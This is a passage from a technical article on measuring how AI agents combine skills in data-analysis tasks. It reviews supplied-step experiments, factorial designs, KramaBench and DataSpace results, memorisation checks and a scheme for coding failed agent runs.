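The researchers tested six small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Granite families. The method showed a difference between two models with similar scores. The smaller Qwen and the larger Granite both scored about 32% on ToT Arithmetic, but on 65 scheduling questions with the same five steps, Qwen failed 23% at every level of help, compared with 8% for Granite.

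The main evidence about combinations comes from similar questions, which ask how many meetings two people could hold. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen succeeded 22% of the time when it was given the hours when both people are free, and 44% when it was also given the possible meeting slots. An and colleagues conclude that such failures often come from interactions between skills.

The doubling doesn't establish that, because the variants reveal steps only in order, so none of them supplied the slots alone. The researchers gave help only on questions the model had first got wrong, so the score without help is zero and the contrast is 44 − 22 − *x*, where *x* is the missing score for slots alone. Anyone who has the list of slots no longer needs the shared free hours, so *x* would probably be close to 44 and the contrast close to −22. The simpler explanation is that the model is bad at working out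 the slots.

The same issue affects any chain of steps in which a later result contains the earlier ones. To test two such steps separately, a tester has to give the system help that fixes one without making the other unnecessary. For example, the tester can state the unit of the cost column, which still leaves the system to choose the file. Supplying West's finished yearly figure would replace both the extraction and the conversion, so it wouldn't test them separately.

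The researchers also report that skills which look adequate alone often fail in context, but their tests of isolated skills are questionable. The models got only 11–29% of the isolated steps that required extracting numbers from a GSM8K problem right, yet they solved most of the full problems, which require the same skill. The isolated steps may have been ambiguous or marked too strictly. The list of common sticking points seems more reliable. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher for ToT Arithmetic, an average of 3.7 of each model's top five sticking points stayed the same.

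### Testing every combination

A design that includes every combination of supplied steps is called a full factorial. It has the conditions that STaD lacks. CapaBench, which Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, introduced, uses such a design but replaces parts of an agent instead of supplying correct results. The agent has four modules:

- Planning splits the task into smaller ones.
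- Reasoning works out what to do next.
- Action turns that decision into a command.
- Reflection looks for the cause of an error.

By default, a weak model, Llama 3 8B, runs all four modules. The researchers replaced it with a test model in every possible subset of the modules, which gives 16 configurations per test model. The nine test models share the configuration in which Llama 3 8B runs all four modules, so there are 136 different configurations, each run on more than 1,000 tasks of five kinds. A stronger module can still make mistakes, so a small gain may mean that the new module also performs poorly.

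The most useful module depended on the task. On maths, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for every module raised the score from 18.0% to 83.4%. Measured by Shapley values, action accounted for 44 points of that gain, reasoning for 13, and planning and reflection for 4 each. On operating-system tasks, reasoning accounted for 46 of the 60 points gained and action for 7. Reflection contributed little in most tests. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

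The 2025 paper describes Shapley values as capturing interactions, but they only average their effects into each module's share. A later version, *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), extends the benchmark to seven kinds of task and does discuss pairs of modules. It reports that reasoning and action have the strongest positive synergy in maths and theorem proving.

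The 16 scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on algebra don't fit that description. When the weak model handles planning and reflection, the scores are 21.6% with no replacement, 38.0% with reasoning replaced, 58.8% with action replaced and 69.6% with both replaced. The contrast is −5.6 points. In the other three settings of planning and reflection, it ranges from −8.8 to +0.8 points. With 250 problems, the uncertainty could be around ten points either way, so these scores are compatible with no interaction.

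Replacing one module at a time can mislead. Replacing only planning lowered the score from 21.6% to 18.4%, but replacing it after reasoning and action had already been replaced raised the score from 69.6% to 78.0%.

Yang and colleagues also built mixed agents by choosing, for each module, the model with the highest Shapley value. On shopping tasks, the mixed agent scored 43.3%, against 37.5% for the best single model. On maths, it scored 83.8%, slightly below the 86.6% of an agent that used Qwen2.5 32B for everything. They calculated each model's values from combinations with Llama 3 8B, so the values don't measure how the chosen models work with one another.

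The same design can test parts that a developer adds to an agent. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five prompt components on two-fact questions, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With tool use alone, the agent scored 28.4 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer. Adding only structured reasoning lowered the score to 21.7, and adding only reflection lowered it to 21.2. Adding both gave 27.1, a contrast of +12.6 points with the 14.5 expected if the two drops added up.

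Liu then repeated the main configurations ten times. The averages were 23.3, 21.5, 19.3 and 22.0, which give a contrast of only 4.5 points, so most of the apparent synergy was probably noise. The choice of components mattered much less for a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 39.6 with tool use alone and 39.8 with all five components.

### Supplying the questions instead of the answers

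A tester can also tell the system what the steps are and let it carry them out. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, 2026) did this with questions that require two documents, often in different languages. One asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second gives her position, chief of protocol. The researchers dropped questions the models could answer without both documents.

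A compositional failure here means that a model answers both sub-questions correctly but gets the whole question wrong. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, these failures made up as much as 18% of wrong answers when the questions and documents were all in Chinese, and averaged 5–11% when languages were mixed. These are shares of wrong answers, not of all questions, so they aren't comparable with a composition gap. In at least 82% of the wrong answers, the model had also failed a sub-question.

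The model also failed the first sub-question for up to 33% of the mixed-language questions it answered correctly. So a system can fail a step when tested on it separately and still complete the whole task correctly.

The researchers asked the model the first sub-question, put its answer into the second, and then asked the original question with both sub-questions and answers in the prompt. As in the two-call experiments with small skills, they passed the model's own output back to it. On the compositional failures, the procedure raised the average word-overlap score from 7.16% to 39.77%, a larger gain than asking the model to think step by step.

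Replacing the model's own answers with correct ones helped more on the full set than on these questions, where it made little further difference, as expected, since the model had already answered the parts correctly. Missing facts therefore probably didn't cause the compositional failures. But the answer to the second sub-question is also the answer to the whole question, so a score near 40% is strangely low when the prompt contains that answer. Some of the remaining errors may be answers in the wrong language or with different wording, which would lower the word-overlap score. Meng and colleagues treat the method as a diagnostic upper bound, because a real user wouldn't have the correct sub-questions ready.

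### How supplied results can mislead

Supplying a correct intermediate result may not improve the final outcome if a later component makes poor use of it. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) studied an agent without a language model that chooses investments in a simulated market. One component estimates whether the market is rising, stagnating or in crisis, and the next uses that estimate to generate possible returns. Supplying the true state of the market produced no clear gain. The estimates were poor, but the generator preserved only 29% of the difference in average returns between rising markets and crises, so it would have hidden the benefit of better estimates. Alzahrani therefore records such a result as "unresolved" instead of concluding that the first component works well. A tester can resolve it by repairing both components together.

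Supplying correct results also shortens the task. A system that is told which file to use makes fewer tool calls and has more of its token limit left for the calculation, so its score may rise even if it would have chosen the right file on its own. Leaving the other files in the folder, as in the matched tests, reduces this effect. The oracle condition in KramaBench, a data-analysis benchmark covered in the next section, may raise scores for the same reason.

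Another useful control is to add unhelpful text of the same length, which should leave everything else in place. Liu compared real components with meaningless padding. With the padding, the agent scored about 3 out of 100, no better than with no components at all, so the padding had apparently replaced the tools as well. The comparison shows that the components have an effect, but not whether a longer prompt does harm.

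Supplying a correct intermediate result can also reveal how to approach the task. A tester who tells the system "the cost column is in euros per year" gives it the unit, but also alerts it that units matter. To separate these effects, the tester can add a condition with only a hint, such as "check the unit of the cost column", similar to the warning in *ArrivalBench*.

An and colleagues ran a control of this kind on questions that their scaffolding had fixed. They kept each variant's structure but replaced the supplied values with placeholders. Three models then solved only 7.6%, 13.3% and 14.4% of the questions, so the structure alone explains little of the gain.

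The researchers present this control as evidence against leaked information, but the placeholders would also remove any leaked answer, so the control can't rule out that the values give away the final answer. In one ToT Arithmetic question, Brandon is free from 11 to 12:30 and from 2:30 to 4:30, and Levi from 9 to 11:30 and from 4:30 to 5. The model has to count the possible half-hour meetings that start on the hour or half hour. The steps are to find the shared time, list the slots, count them and put the count into a required format. Once a variant includes the list of slots, which contains only 11:00, the answer is obvious, and the next variant includes the answer itself.

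A tester can check for leaks more directly by giving a model the supplied results without the original question. The researchers did this to find out whether their steps were complete, and the model reproduced the final answer for 87.5–99.3% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. This suggests the steps were largely complete, but it also means that a variant with nearly every step solved leaves little to test. In the energy request, a tester should supply the right file and the unit, but not the table of percentage rises.

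### Which conditions to run first

Each additional step doubles the number of conditions, so four steps need 16 and ten need 1,024. Trying each of 100 requests three times under all 16 conditions would take 4,800 runs. A tester with less money can learn most of what matters from a few conditions, run in roughly this order.

1. Run the task with no help and with every step supplied. In the invented example, 20% of requests fail even with both kinds of help, so those failures have another cause, such as faulty code or a wrong answer key. If full help barely raises the score, the tester should look for that cause before testing any single step.

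2. Start from full help and withhold one step at a time. In the example, the score falls by 28 points without the named dataset and by 34 without the clear descriptions. These losses are much easier to detect than the gains of 6 and 12 from supplying each by itself, because no other failing step hides them.

3. Supply each step by itself. This finds steps that can stand in for each other, which withholding misses. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) gives the example of an out-of-date address that has no effect while an agent also has a trusted one, but influences it once the trusted one is gone.

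4. For the two or three steps with the largest effects, run the pairs that are still missing and calculate their contrasts.

| Steps | Every combination | First three stages only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 6 | 64 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22 |

There are also ways to approximate Shapley values with fewer runs. *AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates them for an agent's tools by random sampling, and *Agent That Matters* found that leaving out one agent at a time was a reliable substitute in teams with a hierarchy. Both methods estimate average contributions, so they can't replace the tests of pairs.

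Another way to save money is to give help only on requests that the system has already failed, as An and colleagues did. This misses cases where help does harm, so the tester should also include a sample of requests that the system solved. The tester should also repeat the failed requests without help. If the system failed 60 requests and solves 9 of them on a second attempt without help, a kind of help with which it also solves 9 has probably done nothing.

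## Measuring extraction, coding and data handling in one task

Several benchmarks now set real tasks like the invented energy request, in which a system must find the right files, work out what the columns mean, extract values and write code. KramaBench is especially useful because it scores the final answer, the plan and the individual steps of the same tasks. However, its published figures for the parts and the whole come from different systems, so they can't be compared directly.

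*KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) contains 104 questions based on findings from published studies and reports about archaeology, astronomy, biomedicine, the environment, law and wildfires. The March 2026 version has 633 sub-tasks and about 1,700 files. For each question, one contributor wrote a program that produces the answer, a second tried to solve the question independently, and a third compared the two solutions and cleared up ambiguities.

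### One task and its steps

For the archaeology questions, the system gets a folder with five files on radiocarbon dates, climate measurements, conflicts, Roman cities and world cities. One question asks for the average potassium level "from the first and last time the study recorded people" in the Maltese area, assuming potassium changes linearly between samples. The reference solution has seven steps.

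| Step | Main ability it needs |
|---|---|
| Open the radiocarbon and climate files | Choosing data |
| Remove empty rows and columns | Handling data |
| Turn radiocarbon dates into calendar years | Reading what a column means |
| Turn climate dates into calendar years | Reading what a column means |
| Find the earliest and latest year with people | Extraction |
| Estimate potassium for every year in between | Coding |
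| Average those values | Coding |

The two files use different units for age. The radiocarbon file gives ages in years before 1950, while the climate file gives them in thousands of years. The only sign of this is the "ky" in the column name "Age_ky.1". An age of 8 in the climate file means about 6050 BC. A system that missed the unit would date that sample to 1942, and its program would either crash or return a wrong average without warning.

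The question could also reasonably be read as a request for the average of just two values, one for the first date and one for the last. A system that read it this way could do every step correctly and still get the answer wrong.

### Three scores from different systems

The end-to-end score in KramaBench is an average of marks between 0 and 1, so it isn't quite the share of tasks solved. Some answers get only 0 or 1, but lists and approximate numbers can get partial credit. An approximate number gets 1/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the relative error, so an estimate twice the true value gets half a mark.

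For the design score, a language model reads the system's program and counts how many of the reference solution's key steps the program includes. For the sub-task score, the system answers a separate question about each step, such as which files contain the potassium levels and the dates.

| Score | Best result | Who achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, all files | 55.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in smolagents DR |
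| End-to-end, right files only | 62.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in smolagents Reflexion |
| Design | 41.7% | o3 in DS-Guru, one attempt |
| Sub-tasks | 22.1% | o3 in DS-Guru, several attempts |
| End-to-end, all files | 76.8% | Nine human practitioners |

Both smolagents harnesses use an open-source toolkit from the company Hugging Face. In smolagents DR, one agent searches the files, writes code and reads the results in a loop. Reflexion adds agents that evaluate its work. DS-Guru, which Lai and colleagues wrote, is much simpler. It gives the model a sample of each file once and prompts it for a plan and a program. In the version with several attempts, the model also receives the program's results and error messages and can correct the program.

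The 22% score on sub-tasks and the 56% score on whole tasks come from different models in different harnesses, so the gap doesn't show that systems do far better on whole tasks than on their parts. The researchers report no design or sub-task scores for smolagents. A fairer comparison uses o3 in DS-Guru throughout.

| What o3 received | End-to-end | Design | Sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| File names only | 5.9% | 39.8% | 10.7% |
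| A sample of each file | 16.7% | 41.7% | 17.3% |
| Samples, then results and errors from its own program | 25.0% | 38.0% | 22.1% |

In the first two rows, o3 scored lower on whole tasks than on sub-tasks, but with several attempts it scored slightly higher on whole tasks. That higher score would be very strange if every sub-task were a necessary step. A task has about six sub-tasks, and if o3 had an independent 22% chance of getting each one right, it would get all six right about once in 9,000 attempts. Even if its errors all fell in the same tasks, it would get every step right in only about 22% of tasks. Many sub-tasks must therefore be harder than the step they represent, or unnecessary for the final answer.

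In the Maltese example, one sub-task asks for the row numbers that need cleaning in the climate file, and another asks for all the calendar years in that file. A program can drop empty rows and convert a column correctly without anyone listing those row numbers or years. The last two sub-tasks also give inconsistent periods, −7580 to −4050 in one and −4462 to −4055 in the other.

Lai and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that systems fail at simple steps, and for some sub-tasks they are probably right. In one sub-task, the system has to count the beaches covered by a set of water tests. The "Beach Name" column holds both the beach and the sampling point, as in "Cliff Pond (DCR) @ Main", so counting its distinct values overcounts the beaches. Both smolagents DR and DS-Guru failed this sub-task. But the 22% average combines real failures like this one with the effects of awkward questions,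 so it can't serve as a no-interaction baseline.

The design scores stayed near 40% while the end-to-end score rose from 6% to 25%. This suggests that o3 covered few more of the expected steps, and did better mainly because it saw the data and could correct its program.

### How much the right files help

Giving the systems only the right files, a form of oracle input, raised the end-to-end score by 5 points for smolagents DR and 7 points for Reflexion, both with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lai and colleagues conclude that finding the right files is a real problem but not the main one.

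In DS-Guru, however, giving o3 only the right files raised its score by 19 points, and its score on the legal questions rose from 9% to 61%. The legal folder has 136 files. DS-Guru tries to fit a sample of every file into one prompt, and if the prompt becomes too long, it leaves out all the samples. Removing the other files may therefore have let o3 see data it would otherwise have missed, as well as sparing it from having to choose which files to use.

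Yan and colleagues found the same dependence on the harness with a newer model, DeepSeek V4-Flash. Giving the model the right files raised its score by 2 points in their own harness, RADAR, and by 15 points in AutoGen, a harness in which several agents work together. *SANA* (2026) supports the view that analysis is usually the larger problem. It reports that, on 83 adapted KramaBench tasks, ideal data analysis raised the scores of two small OpenAI models by 24 and 15 points, while ideal search raised them by 2 and 6. The search step was artificially added to those tasks, which may be one reason search mattered so little.

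### Checking for remembered answers

KramaBench uses public data and published findings, so a system may get an answer right by remembering it. To test for this, Lai and colleagues changed names and numbers in the files so that remembered answers would be wrong, while a correct program would still produce the right answer for the changed data.

| Model and harness | Original files | Changed files |
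|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, smolagents DR | 55.8% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, smolagents Reflexion | 55.4% | 13.9% |
| o3, smolagents DR | 28.1% | 10.1% |
| o3, DS-Guru, several attempts | 25.0% | 23.0% |

Because the best system lost 43 points, much of its original score may have come from memory. If so, 55.8% overstates how well it could combine searching, reading and coding on unfamiliar data.

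The drop could have other causes, though. Changing Los Angeles to "La-La Land", one of the paper's examples, also takes away legitimate knowledge, such as where the city is. The paper describes changed inputs for 20% of the tasks in one place and for all of them in another. If only 20% had changed inputs, those tasks may already have been harder than the rest.

Memory alone also doesn't explain why o3 lost 18 points in smolagents DR and only 2 in DS-Guru. This may be because DS-Guru makes the model compute its answer in a program, while smolagents DR gives it more freedom to answer from memory.

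### Scores of current models

The strongest current models have passed the human score. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for seven models, each working as a single agent with the same tools and instructions.

| Model | End-to-end | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 45.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.5% | 36.2% |
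| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.2% | 2.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.0% | 18.7% |

With 104 tasks, scores near 80% are uncertain by roughly eight points either way, so the top three models are about level with the human practitioners or better. Yet the judging model found fewer than half of the expected steps in their programs. Lai and colleagues intended the list to include only steps that every correct solution needs, so either the list contains optional steps or the judging model misses steps that a program performs compactly. Opus 5.5 also scored 32 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their design scores were nearly the same. The design score is therefore a poor measure of whether a system can plan a successful analysis.

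Memory could also have helped the top models, since Sourati and colleagues didn't use the changed files. But across the study's benchmarks, these three models used tools in almost every run, and most of their answers appeared in tool output, which makes pure recall less likely. GPT-5.5, by contrast, answered 89% of the KramaBench questions without tools. It still scored about 19% on those questions, through memory, lucky guesses or partial marks.

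When GPT-5.5 did use tools, it scored 46%. The model chose when to use them, so those questions may have been easier or harder than the rest. But its low overall score seems to come largely from a habit of answering before looking at the data. A separate test of coding or extraction wouldn't reveal this habit, because the tester would give the model the data. GPT-5.4 had a milder form of the habit, and switching on its reasoning raised its KramaBench score from 37% to 72%.

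Sourati and colleagues had other language models identify why answers were wrong when the model had used tools. Across all the benchmarks, the judging models attributed about 40% of these errors to selecting the wrong data and only 9% to faulty computation. The judging models agreed only moderately, but the difference is large. Once a model looks at the data, choosing what to compute on is apparently much harder than the computation.

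### How much the harness changes the score

Yan and colleagues' comparison of seven harnesses, mentioned in the first section, used KramaBench's tasks. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, scores ranged from 16% in DS-Guru to 72% in RADAR, and with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 22% to 74%. Switching between the two models inside RADAR changed the score by less than 2 points. DS-Guru is deliberately minimal and RADAR is the researchers' own design, so a developer choosing among full-featured harnesses would probably see smaller differences.

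RADAR's gains show how a harness can supply part of an ability. Suppose a model writes code that selects rows where the country is "United States". If RADAR has a complete list of the column's values and the list contains only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects the code and shows the model those values. Removing such checks lowered the score with DeepSeek V4-Flash from 72% to 65%. Removing RADAR's system for exploring files, while keeping the checks, lowered it from 72% to 62%.

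*DataSpace* measures models and harnesses separately on a larger set of tasks. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built it for KDD Cup 2026, a data-analysis competition. Its 410 tasks require complete tables as answers, drawn from folders that can include spreadsheets, databases, long documents and videos, in Chinese and English. The researchers ran the same model, MiMo-V2.5, in five harnesses.

| Harness | Tasks solved with MiMo-V2.5 |
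|---|---|
| Grok Build | 46.3% |
| Claude Code | 44.6% |
| DataSpace-Agent | 39.3% |
| Codex | 34.9% |
| Smolagents | 31.0% |

The 15-point difference between the best and worst harnesses is too large to be chance, though the two best are only seven tasks apart. Every harness had 30 minutes per task, but each planned and managed its context in its own way, so the comparison doesn't show which feature helped. When the researchers kept DataSpace-Agent and changed the model, scores ranged from 28.5% for MiniMax M3 to 66.3% for Grok 4.5. Those models date from April to July 2026, so the leading models of late 2026 are missing.

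The ten best entries in the competition all turned the contents of documents or videos into structured data before computing with it. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), who also organised the competition, found in *A Design Space for Data Agents* that seven of the ten then checked the extracted content or its completeness. Nine limited how often the agent could try to repair its work. There is no comparison with weaker entries, so these features may not explain why the ten did best.

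The winning entry chose which tables to use by having a model vote over several rounds. For 33 tasks, the researchers compared its choices with the tables that model-written solutions had used. In five tasks, the entry had left out at least one of those tables. In two of these five, the missing table had received no votes in any of five rounds, so repeated agreement didn't guarantee a complete selection. The agent could still open the tables it hadn't selected, so it had a chance to recover.

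A harness that helps one model can hurt another. In one setup tested by Sourati and colleagues, a planner split each question among specialist agents, and another agent checked their results. On KramaBench, this raised GPT-5.5's score by an average of 45 points, because the planner required evidence from the data. The same setup lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 6 points and hardly changed Opus 5.5's.

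Settings such as reasoning effort also affect scores. *Argo-Bench* (2026) reports that raising Opus 5.5's reasoning effort from low to medium added 17 points on a benchmark of business data tasks. A tester who uses the same harness for the parts and the whole should also keep these settings the same.

### Three other comparisons of parts and wholes

WebDS is an older benchmark of data-science tasks on websites. An agent using GPT-4o, a model now mainly of historical interest, scored 81.1% on an existing browsing benchmark but 13.2% on WebDS. Browsing ability clearly wasn't enough for web-based data science. But the comparison can't show that browsing and analysis interfere with each other, because WebDS has different tasks, which are longer and also require analysis.

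In late 2025, the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, tested AI systems on broadband data. The systems completed 52% of the tasks that required downloading a single file and none of those that required several files or an analysis. This is a closer comparison, since all the tasks concern the same subject. But if a system downloads each file correctly 52% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get three files right only 14% of the time and five files 4% of the time. On a small set of tasks, compounding errors alone could produce a score of zero. The analysis tasks also require an ability that the single-file downloads don't test.

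*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, August 2026) tested 15 models as agents on 275 data science tasks, which they carried out on an ordinary computer desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 56.7% of the tasks, compared with 85.1% for three human participants. The model solved 63.9% of single-stage tasks, such as exploring a dataset, and 51.2% of those with several stages.

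The difference of about 13 points is smaller than compounding errors would produce. If each stage succeeded 63.9% of the time independently, two stages would both succeed only 41% of the time. But stages on a desktop aren't independent, because they share requirements such as being able to open a code editor. An agent that can't do this will fail regardless of the number of stages. The tasks with several stages are also different tasks, so they may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to combining stages.

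The benchmark allowed agents only 15 actions per task, which may have been too few for long tasks. Raising the limit to 50 increased GPT-4o's success rate only from 24.5% to 25.8%, but a stronger agent might make better use of the extra actions. The benchmark also measures how well a model controls a screen. Open models solved at most 1% of the tasks, almost always because they misjudged what was on the screen, so their scores are very weak evidence of how well they analyze data.

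### Choices for someone building such a test

#### Where the tasks come from

Published studies provide realistic questions with known answers, but models may have seen those answers. DataSpace takes existing sets of questions with matching database queries, draws a new sample of rows for each task, and reruns the query to get a new answer. This makes remembered answers less useful while keeping the type of question realistic. An organisation testing systems for its own work can use private files and past requests if someone has checked the old answers.

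Whatever the source, it is worth preparing a second version of each task with changed values and rerunning the reference program to get the new answers. If a system does much worse on the changed versions, it probably answered some of the original tasks from memory. Changing the numbers but keeping real place names and units would still let the system use its general knowledge, which would avoid one weakness of the KramaBench test.

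#### Which wrong files to include

A folder needs wrong files that a careful person would have to rule out. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) reports an average table-selection score of 95.8% on small, clean databases, and concludes that such databases don't test data discovery at a realistic scale. A large number of files, such as the more than 1,500 in KramaBench's astronomy folder, isn't enough either, because some wrong files are easy to reject. For example, a file about Roman cities is clearly irrelevant to a question about potassium. The all-customers file in the energy request is a better distractor, because using it produces a believable wrong answer.

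Each task should also have a version with only the files it needs and one with a few irrelevant files added. For some tests, Lai and colleagues cut the folders to at most ten files, usually the needed ones and random others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in smolagents DR scored 55.8% with all files, 58.1% with the reduced folders and 60.7% with only the needed files. Differences this small could be noise, so measuring the effect of irrelevant files requires more tasks or repeated runs.

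#### How to check answers

A program can check a complete table consistently, but strict rules may fail the whole table over a small formatting mistake. DataSpace ignores column titles and column order but rejects a table with an extra column. Li and colleagues examined 136 of Grok 4.5's failures on DataSpace and found that in 60 of them, the agent had the result it needed but then added or left out columns. Accepting those 60 would have raised its score from 66% to as much as 81%.

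Whether to accept outputs that depart from the requested format depends on how people will use them. An extra column may be harmless to an analyst but break an automatic report. A tester can record two results for each task, one for correct values and one for exact format, and use the first to study how abilities combine. For that purpose, marking approximate numbers right or wrong within a stated tolerance is better than giving half a mark for an answer that is double the correct value.

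Free-text answers are harder to check than numbers, names or tables. Lai and colleagues used a language model to mark some of them, and it agreed with human markers 84% of the time. Errors at that rate could hide or create a gap of several points, so questions with the more easily checked kinds of answer are preferable where the work allows.

#### How to write sub-tasks

A sub-task is most useful if every correct solution requires it and the system can answer it without guessing what the tester means. In the Maltese example, a good sub-task would be to give the calendar year of a particular climate sample, because this tests the unit directly and has a single short answer. Asking the system to clean every row mainly tests whether it cleans the file the same way as the reference program.

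People should attempt the sub-tasks as well as the whole tasks. If several competent analysts solve a task but disagree on one of its sub-tasks, the sub-task needs rewriting. The tester should then run every system on both the whole tasks and the sub-tasks and publish the results for each item, because averages like KramaBench's aren't enough to calculate a composition gap.

#### How to measure human performance

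The human score on KramaBench comes from nine people, each of whom worked on only some of the tasks. They scored 100% on the nine biomedical tasks and 58% on the twelve archaeology tasks. This difference may reflect who received which tasks as much as how hard the tasks were. Having at least two people attempt each task would help separate these explanations.

Human mistakes can also reveal problems with the test. Lai and colleagues traced 46% of the human mistakes to a wrong analysis plan, such as an incorrect grouping, and 24% to missing knowledge of the field. In many of the cases blamed on missing knowledge, the person's interpretation was consistent but differed from the reference. A system that made the same choice would also be marked wrong. The tester should accept both interpretations or add the missing definition to the question, then repeat the human test on the corrected version.

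## Finding the step that went wrong

Supplying correct intermediate results shows which steps hurt a system's performance the most, but not what the system did wrong at those steps. To find that out, a tester has to read individual failed runs. A mistake often becomes visible far from where it occurred. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of data agents, *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, that even an explicit error is often only a later symptom and gives little evidence of which step caused it.

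### Reading a failed run

The tester needs a log of every tool call, with its exact inputs and full result. Harnesses often shorten long results before passing them to the model, so the log should also contain what the model received. Otherwise the tester may blame the model for overlooking a line that the harness had removed.

Here is the log of an invented run on the analyst's question about energy costs.

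| Step | What the system did | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the folder | Three files with similar names | Right |
| 2 | Opened the household file | Yearly costs, with West's 2025 value missing | Right |
| 3 | Read the first 20 lines of the description file | Nothing on the cost column, which comes later in the file | First wrong decision: went on without the unit |
| 4 | Searched the report for West | "170 euros a month" | Right |
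| 5 | Put 170 in West's empty cell | A complete table | Follows from step 3 |
| 6 | Computed the percentage rises | West −91%, East +10% | Correct code, but a missed warning sign |
| 7 | Answered "East" | Wrong answer | Follows from step 3 |

The first wrong decision is in step 3, although the first wrong number doesn't appear until step 5. To separate a mistake from its consequences, the tester can ask whether each step was reasonable given what the system had found and assumed so far. Copying 170 into the table was reasonable for a system that took the column to be monthly, but it was not reasonable to assume a unit without reading to the end of the description file. The tester should also note that the system missed a warning sign in step 6, because checking the 91% fall could have led it to find and correct the mistake.

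Some wrong decisions do no harm because the system corrects them. For example, a system may open the all-customers file, notice that it includes factories, and switch to the household file. The decision to mark is therefore the first wrong one that the system never corrected and that affected the final answer.

The tester can check the diagnosis by restarting the run from step 3 several times with the missing line and several times without it. If the system consistently answers "West" with the line and "East" without it, the diagnosis is probably right. If the system still fails with the line, the run may contain a second, independent mistake, which the tester should mark separately.

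### A coding scheme for data tasks

To compare causes across many runs, the tester gives each run a code for its first uncorrected mistake. Seven codes cover most failures in data tasks.

| Code | When to use it | Example from the energy request |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dataset | The system used a file or database that doesn't fit the question | Uses the all-customers file |
| Right dataset, wrong column | The right file has the data, but in another column | Uses energy consumption instead of cost |
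| Misread unit or category | The column is right, but the system misunderstood its values | Takes yearly costs to be monthly |
| Failed extraction | The system took the wrong value from the right text | Takes North's bill from the report instead of West's |
| Wrong plan | Even perfect execution would give a wrong answer | Compares rises in euros instead of percentages |
| Wrong code | The plan is right, but the code does something else | Divides by the 2025 cost instead of the 2024 cost |
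| Runtime error | The run stopped before the system gave an answer | Reaches the time limit |

Before classifying failures, the tester should set aside runs that failed because of the test itself, such as those with a wrong answer key, and label formatting problems separately. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, found that in 22 of 147 runs, the marking program rejected an otherwise acceptable answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 because it had one extra layer of formatting. Counting those runs as coding or planning failures would have understated the model's ability.

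### Checking that two coders agree

The boundaries between these codes are not always clear. If a system never looks up the unit, one coder may call this a misread unit and another a wrong plan, because the plan lacked a step for checking units. Two people should therefore code the same sample of runs without seeing each other's codes.

The share of runs on which they agree is easy to calculate but flatters them, since two coders who both use one code very often will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

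κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned codes at random but used each code just as often. Suppose two coders agree on 75 of 100 runs, and each used the seven codes, in the order of the table, for 30%, 10%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 5% of runs. The squares of these shares add up to 0.185, which is *p*ₑ, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.185) / (1 − 0.185), or 0.69. With 100 runs, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.59 to 0.80.

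By a common convention, kappa values from 0.4 to 0.6 are moderate and values from 0.6 to 0.8 are substantial. It is more useful to look at which codes the coders confuse. If most disagreements are between "misread unit" and "wrong plan", the coders can agree on a rule for choosing between them, such as using "misread unit" whenever stating the unit would have fixed the run, and then code a fresh sample. They should calculate kappa before discussing their disagreements, because discussion can produce agreement on almost anything. They should also compare which step each coder marked, since two coders can choose the same code for different mistakes.

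### The Data Agent Benchmark

The largest error analysis of this kind comes from the Data Agent Benchmark (DAB), which Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) present in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* Some of the researchers work for Hasura, which sells a data agent called PromptQL. They based the benchmark on interviews with its business customers in six industries, including finance and healthcare, and collected example questions and descriptions of the customers' databases.

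The researchers grouped these examples by theme. They dropped open-ended questions, such as how to improve a support process, and questions that depend on live outside services, because neither kind has a fixed answer. Four properties remained that make real questions difficult:

- The answer requires data from several databases.
- The same customer or product has different identifiers in different databases.
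- Some of the necessary values appear only in free text.
- The question requires specialist knowledge, such as which share price to use when measuring volatility.

#### Making clean data messy

The customers' data was private, so the researchers added these difficulties to public datasets. In a book dataset, they deleted the columns for publisher and publication date and had a language model write the values into sentences in a "details" column. In a dataset of business reviews, they had GPT-4o add each restaurant's location to the text of a review, with instructions to change as little as possible.

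They also altered join keys, the identifiers that link records in different tables. Book 123 became "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in the other. In a set of sales records, they added trailing spaces to a quarter of the ID fields, so an exact comparison would miss those records. They calculated the right answers from the original data so that these changes wouldn't affect them.

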